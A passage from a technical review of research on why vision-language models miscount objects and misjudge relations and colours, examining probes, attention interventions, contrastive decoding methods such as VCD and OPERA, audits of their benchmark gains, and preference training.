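Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used the model itself instead of a trained probe to decode its activations. They copied the activations for one part of a picture into a simple new prompt that asked for a count, then checked which number the model gave. When they copied the activations for the region around the fifth shape, the model answered "five" with a probability of 0.76. Activations for regions around earlier shapes tended to produce lower numbers, as though the model kept a running count across the picture.

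This running count was much less exact than the one for text. The region around the fourth shape produced "five" more often than "four" (0.49 compared with 0.34), whereas the ninth word in a list of repeated words still produced "nine" with a probability of 0.84. Che and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the same model's activations in two dimensions. Pictures with one to four dots formed separate groups, but the groups for larger numbers overlapped.

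These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect accuracy of the probes. One possible explanation is that a trained probe can detect a distinction too faint for the model to use. If so, some wrong counts come from an imprecise internal estimate, and the model has no exact number that its answer contradicts.

In *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, Le, Irawan and Vo (2026) report that spatial detail fades inside the language model. They trained small object detectors on the activations at different stages and scored how well the detectors could draw a box around each shape. The score, average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.705 at the connector to 0.372 in the language model for Qwen3-VL, and from 0.554 to 0.282 for Qwen2.5-VL.

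Pang and colleagues found almost no loss through 40 layers, but their task was easier. Each of their stones filled exactly one image token, and the probe only had to detect whether a black stone was there. Drawing a box also requires the object's outline, which a model could easily lose while keeping the information that the object is there. The outline matters most when objects are close together. The ten models that Le and colleagues tested averaged 39.1% accuracy on the basic layout and 28.2% or lower on every layout with tightly packed shapes.

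They also found errors that vision does not easily explain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the correct count for 20.1% of the pictures with 12 shapes but for none of those with 11. Eleven shapes are no harder to see than twelve, so the model probably goes wrong when it chooses the number word. Pang and colleagues place the main failure at this step. A model that avoids "eleven" out of a habit of wording misrepresents a picture of 11 shapes even if the earlier stages worked well.

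### Attention to the counted parts

All these studies used pictures without a strong expected answer. Only *CounterCount* looked inside models as they counted the parts of familiar things in edited pictures, such as the legs of a parrot given four. In that study, Alzahrani and colleagues marked the counted parts in each edited picture by hand and measured how much attention those parts received from the token that produces the answer. The parts received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B.

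The models may miscount because they attend too little to the image, but the difference could also arise because some pictures are easier. Four large, clearly separated legs might both attract more attention and be easier to count, in which case the attention wouldn't be the cause of the right answer.

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore doubled or tripled the attention on the marked parts in the 5% to 10% of heads that already attended to them most. In some versions they also blocked those heads' attention to the rest of the picture. Across 14 open models, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 3.3 points and the share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.0 points.

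They take this as evidence that the models already had the information and underused it, since the procedure adds nothing to the picture. That is a fair conclusion for the answers that changed, but the gain is only about a twelfth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and edited pictures. It also probably overstates what attention alone can do. The gain reported for each model is the best of 12 settings, and with 554 pictures the best of 12 would look somewhat better than the original by chance. The hand-drawn marks also showed the model where to look, which is a good part of counting.

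However, a small gain doesn't prove that the rest of the evidence is missing. Multiplying attention is a crude change, and it may come too late if the model has already derived "two legs" from recognising a parrot. The counted parts may also be the wrong place to add attention. In simple pictures with a lot of empty space, Hasani and colleagues found more information about the count in the background than in the objects themselves. Transplanted background regions produced the right number with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the objects. In the most cramped pictures, the objects did slightly better (0.48 compared with 0.44). A model might therefore attend little to the legs at the end because information about them is already stored elsewhere.

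The measurements support the modest claim that models sometimes have usable evidence for an unusual count and still give the usual one. This is the clearest case in this research of models answering against available evidence. The measurements don't show that it explains most of the errors on edited pictures.

### Relations and attention that stays put

For relations, the evidence comes mainly from studies of attention. In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that models misjudge relations because they neglect the image. They gradually increased LLaVA-1.5's attention to the whole picture. Its F1 score on POPE, which tests for invented objects, rose steadily by 3.11 points. On Reefknot, which tests relations, a small increase in attention raised the score slightly, but larger ones returned it to its starting level. Increasing attention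 to the whole image evidently helps the model detect objects, such as a cup, more than it helps the model judge relations, such as whether somebody is washing the cup.

They then compared 500 correct descriptions of relations with 500 wrong ones, tracking attention across 50 positions in the text. Attention moved between regions in the correct descriptions, but in the wrong ones it tended to stay on the regions that had received the most attention early on, a pattern they call visual inertia. In the kitchen example, a model that named the dog and kept its attention there might write "on the table" without attending to the area where the dog and table meet.

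Their measure of movement numbers the image patches row by row, like words on a page, and uses the difference between numbers as the distance. Moving down by one patch therefore counts as much as crossing an entire row. A shift from one object to another beside it would barely register, so the measure is of little use for studying left and right.

Correct and wrong descriptions may also differ for other reasons, such as how complicated the scene is. To test whether lingering attention does any harm, Gong and colleagues forced it to linger by mixing the attention from the previous word into the current one. This also spreads attention more thinly, so they ran a control that spread the current attention to the same degree without using the previous word:

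| Weight given to previous attention | Reefknot score | Score of the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.39 | 64.39 |
| 0.25 | 59.61 | 62.27 |
| 0.50 | 54.50 | 59.74 |
| 0.75 | 50.71 | 57.55 |
| 1.00 | 47.68 | 55.86 |

The score fell by 16.7 points at full strength and by 8.5 in the control. About half of the damage could therefore come from spreading attention and half from carrying it over. This split is rough, because the control also made attention move less from word to word. The experiment shows that models need to refresh their attention to judge relations. It can't show how many ordinary mistakes happen because models fail to do so, since it caused the failure deliberately.

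Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, looked for the heads that matter for actions. They changed the verb in a question, for instance from "Does a man hold a surfboard?" to "Does a man ride a surfboard?", and kept the picture the same. For each head, they compared the attention to the image before (A) and after (A′) the change:

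sensitivity = ‖A − A′‖ ÷ ½(‖A‖ + ‖A′‖)

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a head gives a hand, a cup and a wall weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the question is about holding the cup, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 when it is about washing the cup. Its sensitivity is 0.57 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.80. A head that gave the same weights for both verbs would score 0.

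In LLaVA-1.5, the middle layers had the highest scores. In one example, the most sensitive heads attended to a pointing person's hand, while the least sensitive ones attended to irrelevant areas. These attention maps are examples, so they don't establish how often sensitive heads attend to the right area. Because only the question changes, the score also measures where a verb directs a head's attention, but not whether the head can distinguish holding from riding in the area it attends to. To measure that, the experimenters would have to keep the question fixed and change the action in the picture.

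Qin and colleagues suggest that models make errors about actions mainly because they attend too little to the image. Image tokens made up 87.8% of the input to LLaVA-1.5 but received only 4% to 16% of the attention after the first two layers. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because it is also present when the model is right. A model may also need little attention to the image in later layers if it has already moved the relevant information to the text tokens, as happens with counts.

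Both groups used their findings to build remedies, but neither tested whether the true relation can be read from the activations when the model states a false one. The model may have made a claim without enough evidence because attention never reached the place where the dog and table meet, or it may have contradicted evidence already in its activations that the dog was under the table. Attention maps can't distinguish between these cases. A probe trained on pairs of pictures with the positions swapped would be a better test.

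### Which colour belongs to which object

Attributes raise what psychologists call the binding problem, which is how a system keeps track of which properties go with which objects. A model shown a red cup and a blue plate might detect both colors and both objects but still describe a blue cup.

Attribute probes are easy to misread. A probe that detects whether a picture contains anything red would succeed on a picture of a red cup and a blue plate even if the model did not represent which object was red. A proper test also needs pictures of a blue cup and a red plate, so that the probe can succeed only if it detects which colour belongs to which object.

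Pang and colleagues designed the Go boards to study counting, but the results are also some evidence on binding. Their probe told black stones from white ones at each position almost perfectly through most of Qwen3-VL-32B, so colour and place evidently stayed together. However, each stone had its own token, which makes binding about as easy as it can be. In a photograph, a cup covers many tokens, some of which also contain part of the plate.

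*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* showed with recoloured objects that a model can report both the colour in a picture and the object's usual colour. But when a model wrongly calls a blue strawberry red, its activations may still encode the blue, or the model may have lost that information before it answered.

Findings about counting may not apply to colour. Che and colleagues identified the 20 attention heads that mattered most for each of several tasks. Counting shared more than a third of its heads with tasks that need reasoning, but colour shared very few with any other task. Most of the heads that respond to basic features such as colour and shape were in the first layer, long before counts pass to the text. If models read colours early and through separate heads, an intervention that improves counting might not reduce colour errors. Che and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in training,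 where practice at counting improved scores on general visual reasoning but practice at recognising colours and shapes did not.

### Whether a probe can detect an ungrounded answer

A different kind of probe looks for signs that an answer doesn't depend on the image, whatever the error type. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, applied this to answers that models gave with the image present. Nobody can tell from a single reply whether the model used the image, so they built their label by asking each question twice, with and without it:

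- They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer both times and the two replies used very similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- They labelled it "not mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said that it was unsure or couldn't answer.
- They left out answers for which the model invented something without the image but answered differently, or in different words, with it.

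They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When some wordings produced a mirage-like answer and others did not, they kept one of each as a pair. Both answers in a pair are about the same picture and nearly the same question, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the topic.

The table shows how often three classifiers trained on these pairs predicted the right label. The probes' test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

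| Benchmark | Model | Probe on the run with the image | Probe on the difference between runs | Classifier using only the words of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Ovis2.5-2B | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Ovis2.5-2B | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | Ovis2.5-2B | 68.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
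| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.2% | 76.2% | 45.5% |

The highest numbers come from a probe that subtracts the activations without the image from those with it. This is almost the same comparison that defines the label. If two replies are nearly identical, their activations will tend to be similar too, so the probe may be detecting the similarity used to assign the label.

The probe that uses only the run with the image is a better test of whether a model carries a sign that its answer is ungrounded. It beats the classifier that uses only the words, but modestly, and in one case by just over a point. Ben-Levi and colleagues also report higher scores for some individual attention heads, up to 81% for Qwen3-VL-32B on VQA-RAD, but they chose the best of all the heads by its test score, which favours heads that scored well by chance.

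The label itself is a bigger problem, because a model that answers "yellow" about a banana with and without the picture may still have used the picture when it had one. In the pairs, two answers about the same image can get different labels because a small change of wording led the model, when run without the image, to respond that it had none. The model may have used the image equally well for both answers. The probe therefore predicts something closer to whether the model would have answered without the image than to whether it ignored the image it had.

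A model that would have answered anyway may still make claims without enough evidence, and an internal sign of that risk would matter for the negligence standard. Probes detect such a sign with 57% to 75% accuracy, which is too low for a model to rely on. They detected no trace of it in the image encoder or connector, so it seems to arise in the language model.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model works out a likely answer from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image and describes that. They base this partly on how much the question alone raises the model's confidence in the right answer:

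log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question alone made the right answer less likely. The probes also generally worked best on VQA-RAD. The researchers therefore think the mirages on that benchmark probably mostly involve invented visual content.

The distinction matters for honesty because a model that guesses from the text but writes as though it had looked makes a claim without evidence. A model with a false image inside would be reporting what its activations contain, which is more like misperceiving. But no probe in the study tested for such an image, for example by checking whether the activations for a healthy chest X-ray resemble those for a diseased one when the model wrongly reports disease. The VQA-RAD results could also reflect poor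 guesses from short questions, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis that still needs causal tests.

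## Trials of decoding methods designed against invented objects

If a model's activations record that a cup is red but the model writes "blue", it might be enough to change decoding, the step that selects each word using the model's scores for possible next words. Researchers have proposed many such changes to stop models inventing objects. These methods need no retraining, so anyone who can run an open model can try them. Their best-known results come from POPE and CHAIR, which test only objects. Several later papers reran the methods on relations, and two examined whether the gains on objects were real.

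### Subtracting the scores for a noised image

A model usually decodes in one of two ways. In greedy decoding it always writes the most probable word. In sampling it draws at random, so a word with a probability of 10% comes up one time in ten. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which dates from 2023, changes the scores before the model picks a word. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noise hides detail, so the second set of scores should mostly reflect prior knowledge, and subtracting it should leave what the image contributed:

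new score = (1 + α) × score with real image − α × score with noised image

The number α sets the strength and is usually 1. The new score is then twice the real score minus the noised one.

Suppose someone asks whether there is a bowl in the kitchen photograph, which has none. The noise makes the model fall back on what kitchens usually contain:

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
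|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Noised image | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| After subtraction | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 27% |

The answer changes from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no", but only because the noise made "yes" more likely. If the noised image had instead produced scores of 0.5 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", the new scores would be 3.5 and 1.0, and the probability of the wrong answer would rise to 92%.

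Subtraction can also promote absurd words that were very unlikely with the real image but even less likely with the noised one. VCD therefore has a plausibility limit, which removes every word whose probability with the real image is below a set fraction (usually a tenth) of the top word's. In the example, "no" has a probability of 38% with the real image, which is well above the limit, so VCD keeps it.

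Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) degrades the second run by adding a misleading instruction to the prompt while leaving the image unchanged. Self-introspective decoding (SID) degrades it by keeping only the least informative image tokens.

*Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) divides probabilities instead of subtracting scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given an image is proportional to the answer's prior probability times how well it explains the image, so dividing by the prior should leave only the second factor. For example, a model shown a blue banana might give "yellow" 60% and "blue" 30%, but 90% and 1% without useful image tokens. Dividing gives 0.67 for "yellow" and 30 for "blue", so the method favours "blue". By this reasoning, it should correct colours as well as objects.

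The drawback is that the method discounts prior knowledge, which is often right. If a yellow banana is in deep shadow, the model might give "yellow" 85% and "green" 10% with the image, compared with 95% and 4% without it. The ratios are 0.89 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "green", so the method would choose "green" on very weak evidence.

Hu and colleagues also encourage the model to end its description once its predictions with and without the image become similar. This may be the more interesting part for honesty, because it makes the model more likely to stop when it is no longer using the image.

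### Changing what the model attends to

OPERA links invented objects to attention gathering on a few earlier tokens that summarise the text so far. It penalises continuations that rely too heavily on those tokens, and can go back and replace a word the model has already written. PAI is simpler and strengthens attention to the whole image.

Gong and colleagues tested VCD, OPERA and PAI on both objects and relations. The table shows how many points each method added to LLaVA-1.5's scores. The POPE column gives the average accuracy gain across that benchmark's three versions. Hal-Eval is a benchmark that separates object, attribute, relation and event errors.

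| Method | Objects (POPE) | Relations (Reefknot, yes/no) | Relations (Reefknot, multiple choice) | Relations (Hal-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.83 | +0.32 | +0.15 | +1.26 |
| OPERA | +3.09 | +0.68 | +0.86 | +2.82 |
| PAI | +2.91 | +0.32 | +0.30 | +2.47 |

Reefknot suggests that little of the improvement on invented objects carries over to relations, while Hal-Eval suggests that most of it does. But LLaVA-1.5 scored low on Hal-Eval's relation questions both without OPERA (52.65%) and with it (55.47%).

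The gains on POPE may be overstated. Gong and colleagues report 83.29% accuracy for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random version, but Qin and colleagues measured 87.07%. That is higher than the 86.27% that Gong and colleagues report for the model with VCD.

Even the small Reefknot gains may not come from the methods' special features. Gong and colleagues also ran the unmodified models with beam search, which here kept four candidate answers and chose the most probable overall. Beam search alone added 0.87 points to LLaVA-1.5's yes/no score, more than OPERA did, and it also beat OPERA on InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. VCD takes a lot of time for what it adds, increasing LLaVA-1.5's running time on the benchmark from 15 minutes to 38.

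PAI's results on POPE and Reefknot fit the earlier experiment in which more attention to the whole image helped LLaVA-1.5 with objects but brought no lasting gain on relations. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang and colleagues found that more attention doesn't prevent errors about actions either. On questions whose correct answer was "no", LLaVA-1.5 tended to give the image more attention when it wrongly answered "yes" than when it answered correctly.

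### Why the same method helps on one benchmark and hurts on another

Qin and colleagues used questions about actions to test VCD, ICD and VAF, another method that strengthens attention to the image. For LLaVA-1.5, VCD lowered accuracy from 71.12% to 64.67% on MMRel's photographs but raised it from 62.94% to 68.65% on the R-Bench questions about two marked objects.

The table shows the correct "yes" answers and the correct "no" answers as separate percentages of all questions, both calculated from accuracy and F1.

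| | MMRel accuracy | Right "yes" | Right "no" | R-Bench accuracy | Right "yes" | Right "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.12% | 49.2% | 21.9% | 62.94% | 51.3% | 11.7% |
| VCD | 64.67% | 49.8% | 14.8% | 68.65% | 61.8% | 6.9% |
| VAF | 68.02% | 49.6% | 18.4% | 67.69% | 56.0% | 11.7% |
| ICD | 73.30% | 48.9% | 24.4% | 59.22% | 47.2% | 12.0% |

VCD made LLaVA-1.5 answer yes more often on both MMRel and R-Bench. MMRel has about as many true statements as false ones, and the model already accepted nearly all the true ones, so the extra yes answers were almost all wrong. On R-Bench, most of the extra yes answers were right. Judging from other scores in the same study, "yes" is the correct answer to at least 74% of these R-Bench questions, so a program that always answered yes would have beaten VCD there.

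ICD moved the model slightly towards "no", and its results were better on MMRel and worse on R-Bench, the reverse of VCD's. This difference is much easier to explain if the methods mainly change how readily the model says "yes" than if they change how well it perceives actions.

For the other four models, VCD raised every R-Bench score, but on MMRel's photographs it raised two scores and lowered two. The largest R-Bench gain, from 64.59% to 72.87% accuracy for LLaVA-NeXT, is unreliable because the unmodified model's F1 score is given as 83.15%, and F1 can't exceed 78.5% at that accuracy.

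Nie and colleagues, who created MMRel, ran their own trial with LLaVA-1.5. They also included DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers within the model. These are the accuracies:

| Questions | Unmodified | VCD | OPERA | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, photographs | 50.5% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Actions, photographs | 67.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 69.1% |
| Comparisons, photographs | 61.7% | 62.2% | 74.3% | 60.6% |
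| Positions, DALL-E pictures | 53.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Actions, DALL-E pictures | 60.3% | 61.6% | 50.4% | 53.1% |

Their baseline for actions in photographs is 67.7%, while Qin and colleagues report 71.12%, but VCD lowered the score in both studies. VCD also made yes-bias worse. On questions about positions in photographs, the share of yes answers rose from about 75% to 91%, while accuracy hardly changed.

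OPERA's results are erratic. On DALL-E pictures, it gained 16 points for positions but lost 10 for actions. Each group had more than a thousand questions, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. On the action questions, OPERA confirmed 98% of the true statements but was right only half the time overall, so it must have answered yes to almost everything.

### Actions with plausible alternatives

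On the questions in *Verb Mirage*, where the false actions are always plausible ones, neither VCD nor OPERA was much use to LLaVA-1.5:

| | Yes/no, object named | Yes/no, verb only | Multiple choice, object named | Multiple choice, verb only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 51.0% |
| VCD | 52.4% | 57.9% | 54.3% | 48.9% |
| OPERA | 42.5% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 51.1% |

The multiple-choice results matter most here because a change in yes-bias can't affect them directly. VCD lowered scores by two to three points in both versions, and OPERA made almost no difference.

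Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen-VL's word probabilities before and after contrastive decoding. They found no difference in 18,600 of 20,000 cases, and conclude that the model relies on prior knowledge too heavily for the method to remove its influence. Another possible explanation is that when a model gives one answer a very high probability, the plausibility limit removes every alternative, so the subtraction cannot change the result.

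A further test suggests that LLaVA-1.5 has more information about actions than its answers show. For each action, Wang and colleagues ranked pictures by the probability the model gave to "yes". The ranking had a mean average precision of 68.4, which is higher when pictures of the action are nearer the top. CLIP, an image-and-text matching model, scored 60.5 after training on the same collection of action photographs. LLaVA-1.5 gave higher probabilities to actions that were happening, but it also said yes to most of the others.

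That is a poor fit for a method that pushes answers towards "yes". Requiring a higher probability before the model says "yes" would probably improve its accuracy more. It is also relevant to the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, because a model whose probabilities distinguish true actions from false ones has some basis for hedging.

### Size, colour and number

There is much less evidence on attributes and counts. The closest results in MMRel are for comparisons, such as whether one object is larger than another. OPERA raised accuracy on these from 61.7% to 74.3% in photographs and from 59.1% to 67.9% in pictures generated by SDXL. Precision and recall both increased, so a shift towards answering "yes" can't explain the gain. VCD added half a percentage point on the photographs and five points on the generated pictures. These are the most encouraging results in the trial, but OPERA's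 effects varied enough elsewhere to justify a second test.

MME, a general benchmark, has small subsets on colour, position and count. Nie and colleagues find only 60 relation questions in it. With 60 questions, each answer is worth 1.7 points, and a model whose true accuracy is 75% could score anywhere from about 64% to 86% by chance, so a rise of a few points means very little. MME's overall perception score varies less by chance, but it mixes colour, position and count with other tasks, such as reading text, so it can't show which of them a method improved.

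Gong and colleagues report Hal-Eval's separate attribute score for LLaVA-1.5 with MemVR, a method that gives the model the image features a second time. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.5% on attributes, from 62.2% to 63.7% on objects and from 52.7% to 55.8% on relations. Attributes appear to have improved about as much as objects, but the unmodified model's accuracy and F1 are identical for objects and attributes to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

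None of the relation benchmarks in these trials includes counting. The nearest evidence is the attention experiment in *CounterCount*, which recovered only a small part of the accuracy that models lost on edited pictures. Those pictures would also be a good test for contrastive decoding, which is meant to remove what a model expects, because the expected answer is wrong for them. For example, a model would expect four legs on a dog that has five.

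### Whether the object gains were real

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces the improvements on POPE to two causes that have little to do with seeing objects better. One is the shift towards "yes". Adding noise to the images mostly made LLaVA-1.5 say "no", although it was meant to make the model report objects that weren't there. On the random version of POPE with MSCOCO photographs, the model's yes-rate fell from 39.2% with the real images to 28.2% with noised ones. Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes", as in the second version of the bowl example.

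With VCD, the yes-rate rose to 46.4% and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so these figures imply that the share of absent objects the model confirmed nearly quadrupled, from about 2% to 8%. Accuracy on this test for invented objects still improved because the model also denied fewer objects that were present.

When a model already says yes too often, shifting it further toward yes lowers its accuracy. On adversarial questions about photographs from the GQA collection, VCD raised the yes-rate from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

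To confirm the explanation, Yin and colleagues tried two deliberately crude alternatives. In the first, they instructed the model to answer yes if possible. In the second, they changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the same MSCOCO questions, the first method scored 87.6% and the second scored 89.6%, so the second did better than VCD.

The other cause is the plausibility limit, which makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about a cell phone that isn't there and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The limit removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", and the model then always answers correctly, without any subtraction.

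In Yin and colleagues' tests of three models on three versions of POPE with GQA photographs, VCD added an average of 2.0 points over ordinary sampling, and the limit alone added 1.4. These results support a somewhat weaker claim than theirs, which is that the limit accounts for nearly all of the gain. VCD did better than the limit alone in all nine comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. A shift towards "yes" doesn't obviously explain the remaining gain, because some of the models already answered yes more than half the time. These comparisons are the best evidence for VCD in the study, but the gain has little practical value if greedy decoding is available. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.4% with VCD and sampling, and 80.9% with greedy decoding alone.

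Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the audit to captions. They measured the percentage of captions with at least one invented object (CHAIR-s, where lower is better):

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
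| Sampling with the limit alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

For all three models, the limit worked better without VCD's subtraction than with it, and greedy decoding worked best. Differences in caption length may contribute, since short captions tend to score better on CHAIR. Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's correction with random numbers that had a similar average and spread. LLaVA-1.5 then invented objects in 51.4% of captions, fewer than with VCD.

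### What the correction responds to

A correction that reduces invented objects should discourage "yes" answers more when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues checked this inside LLaVA-1.5 with 9,000 POPE questions. The unmodified model made about 1,300 mistakes. It said an absent object was present in only 257 of these. In the other 80%, it denied an object that was there, so a push towards "yes" can raise the score.

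A probe could tell whether the object was present from layer 8 of the model's 32, so the information a useful correction needs was available early. Bendre and colleagues tested whether VCD's correction used this information by comparing false "yes" answers with true ones. In a random pair of one false and one true answer, the correction favoured "no" more strongly for the false one 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. It also pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

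The likely reason is that the noised image isn't noisy enough to hide the object from the model. A probe could still detect the object fairly well in the second run, so the subtraction cancels much of the information that distinguishes present objects from absent ones.

If the correction ignores the image, a fixed number should do just as well. Bendre and colleagues added the same amount to the "yes" score for every question and adjusted it to get the best result:

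| Method | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% |
| VCD | 85.04% |
| ICD | 85.04% |
| SID | 85.89% |
| Best fixed number | 86.86% |

They chose the number using the same questions on which they tested it. This gives it an advantage over methods run at their standard settings, though the advantage should be small with one number and 9,000 questions. A stricter comparison, which needs no tuning, replaced VCD's individual corrections with their average. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%, so the variation from question to question was making the results worse.

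The case against SID is weaker. Its correction favoured "no" more strongly for the false answer in 69.1% of pairs, clearly above chance. In captioning, it also raised the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones, on average, in all three models. Models choose words by their relative scores, so this is some of the selectivity that contrastive decoding is meant to provide. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the corrections carry no specific signal about hallucination, which is fair for VCD but too strong for SID. Even so, captions contained invented objects more often with SID than with greedy decoding.

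The probe results also bear on honesty, because when LLaVA-1.5 confirms an absent object, its activations often contain a sign that something is wrong. An artificial correction based on the probe's estimate of whether the object was present separated false yes answers from true ones in 88% of pairs. This makes some of the errors look avoidable, but the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, and the model may have no way of using that sign itself.

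Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE and found that 1.7% of its "no" labels were wrong. If that rate applies here, up to 77 of the 257 "yes" answers counted as false could be correct. Wrong "yes" labels were more common, and they inflate the score of any method that makes a model say yes more often.

### Older and smaller models

Most of these trials used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and similar open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The newest models tested were Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, from 2025, in versions with no more than 8 billion. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5, and neither audit tested OPERA or PAI. All of these methods also require access to a model's scores or attention, which is a serious obstacle with closed models.

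Results from one model may not transfer to another, because the effect of a shift towards "yes" depends on how often the model already says "yes". LLaVA-1.5 denied many objects that were present in POPE's photographs, so the shift could correct some of those answers. In MMRel, it already accepted nearly every true statement about actions, so the shift mostly added mistakes.

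## Trials of retraining, answer checking and relation-specific methods

Contrastive decoding changes how a model picks its words without changing the model. Other researchers have retrained the model, had a second system check its answers, or built methods specifically for relations.

### How one pair of captions trains a model

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. A pair for the kitchen photograph might be "Three red cups stand on the table" (preferred) and "Three blue cups stand on the table" (rejected). The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original:

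gap = log [P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(β × gap)

P is the probability the model now gives a sentence, and P₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β (often 0.1) sets how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start of training, the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the red sentence and halves that of the blue one, the gap rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

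Because the two sentences differ in one word, training on this pair mostly shifts probability from "blue" to "red", which the model could achieve by reading colours better. But if the preferred sentence were "Three cups stand on the table", the same loss would teach it to leave colours out. The choice of pairs therefore strongly affects whether a model learns to read details more accurately or to omit them.

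### Training on a model's own contradictions

Han and colleagues build preference pairs from the contradictions described earlier, in which a model denies a detail of its own caption. The model writes three answers for each image, then responds to yes/no questions about the claims in each. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one with fewer denied claims. For LLaVA-1.5, this method produced about 46,600 pairs without human labels, although GPT-4 extracted the claims about attributes and relations.

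On AMBER, the model's overall F1 score rose from 74.7% to 85.2%, and the share of its captions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the untrained model starts from 77.7% and 29.4% in another of the paper's tables.

The results by error type are much less even. All the methods below start from LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the other five are earlier attempts to reduce hallucination by training:

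| Method | Existence accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Attribute F1 | Relation accuracy | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.5% | 72.0% | 64.6% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| AMP-MEG | 56.6% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 67.1% | 64.2% |
| BPO | 72.6% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| Less-is-more | 81.7% | 76.4% | 74.5% | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 62.6% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 90.4% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
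| Han and colleagues | 91.7% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 64.5% | 67.0% |

Every trained model has lower relation accuracy than the untrained one. Han and colleagues' own method gains 20 points on existence and loses more than nine on relations. Its relation F1 rises slightly in their table, but they write in the text that it fell to 64.2%.

Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions here because AMBER calculates F1 for the answer "no". The published precision and recall show how often each model said no to false statements and to true ones, and d′, the measure of discrimination used with HumbleBench, follows from those rates:

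| Model and questions | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, attributes | 51% → 77% | 7% → 24% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, relations | 60% → 87% | 16% → 51% | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, attributes | 66% → 75% | 13% → 18% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, relations | 57% → 89% | 23% → 30% | 0.9 → 1.7 |

After training, LLaVA-1.5 rejected half of the true statements about relations. It had become more likely to answer no, but no better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Its gain on attributes also came from this shift, which helped because the model had previously answered yes too often. BPO shifted further, answering no to about 90% of the relation questions.

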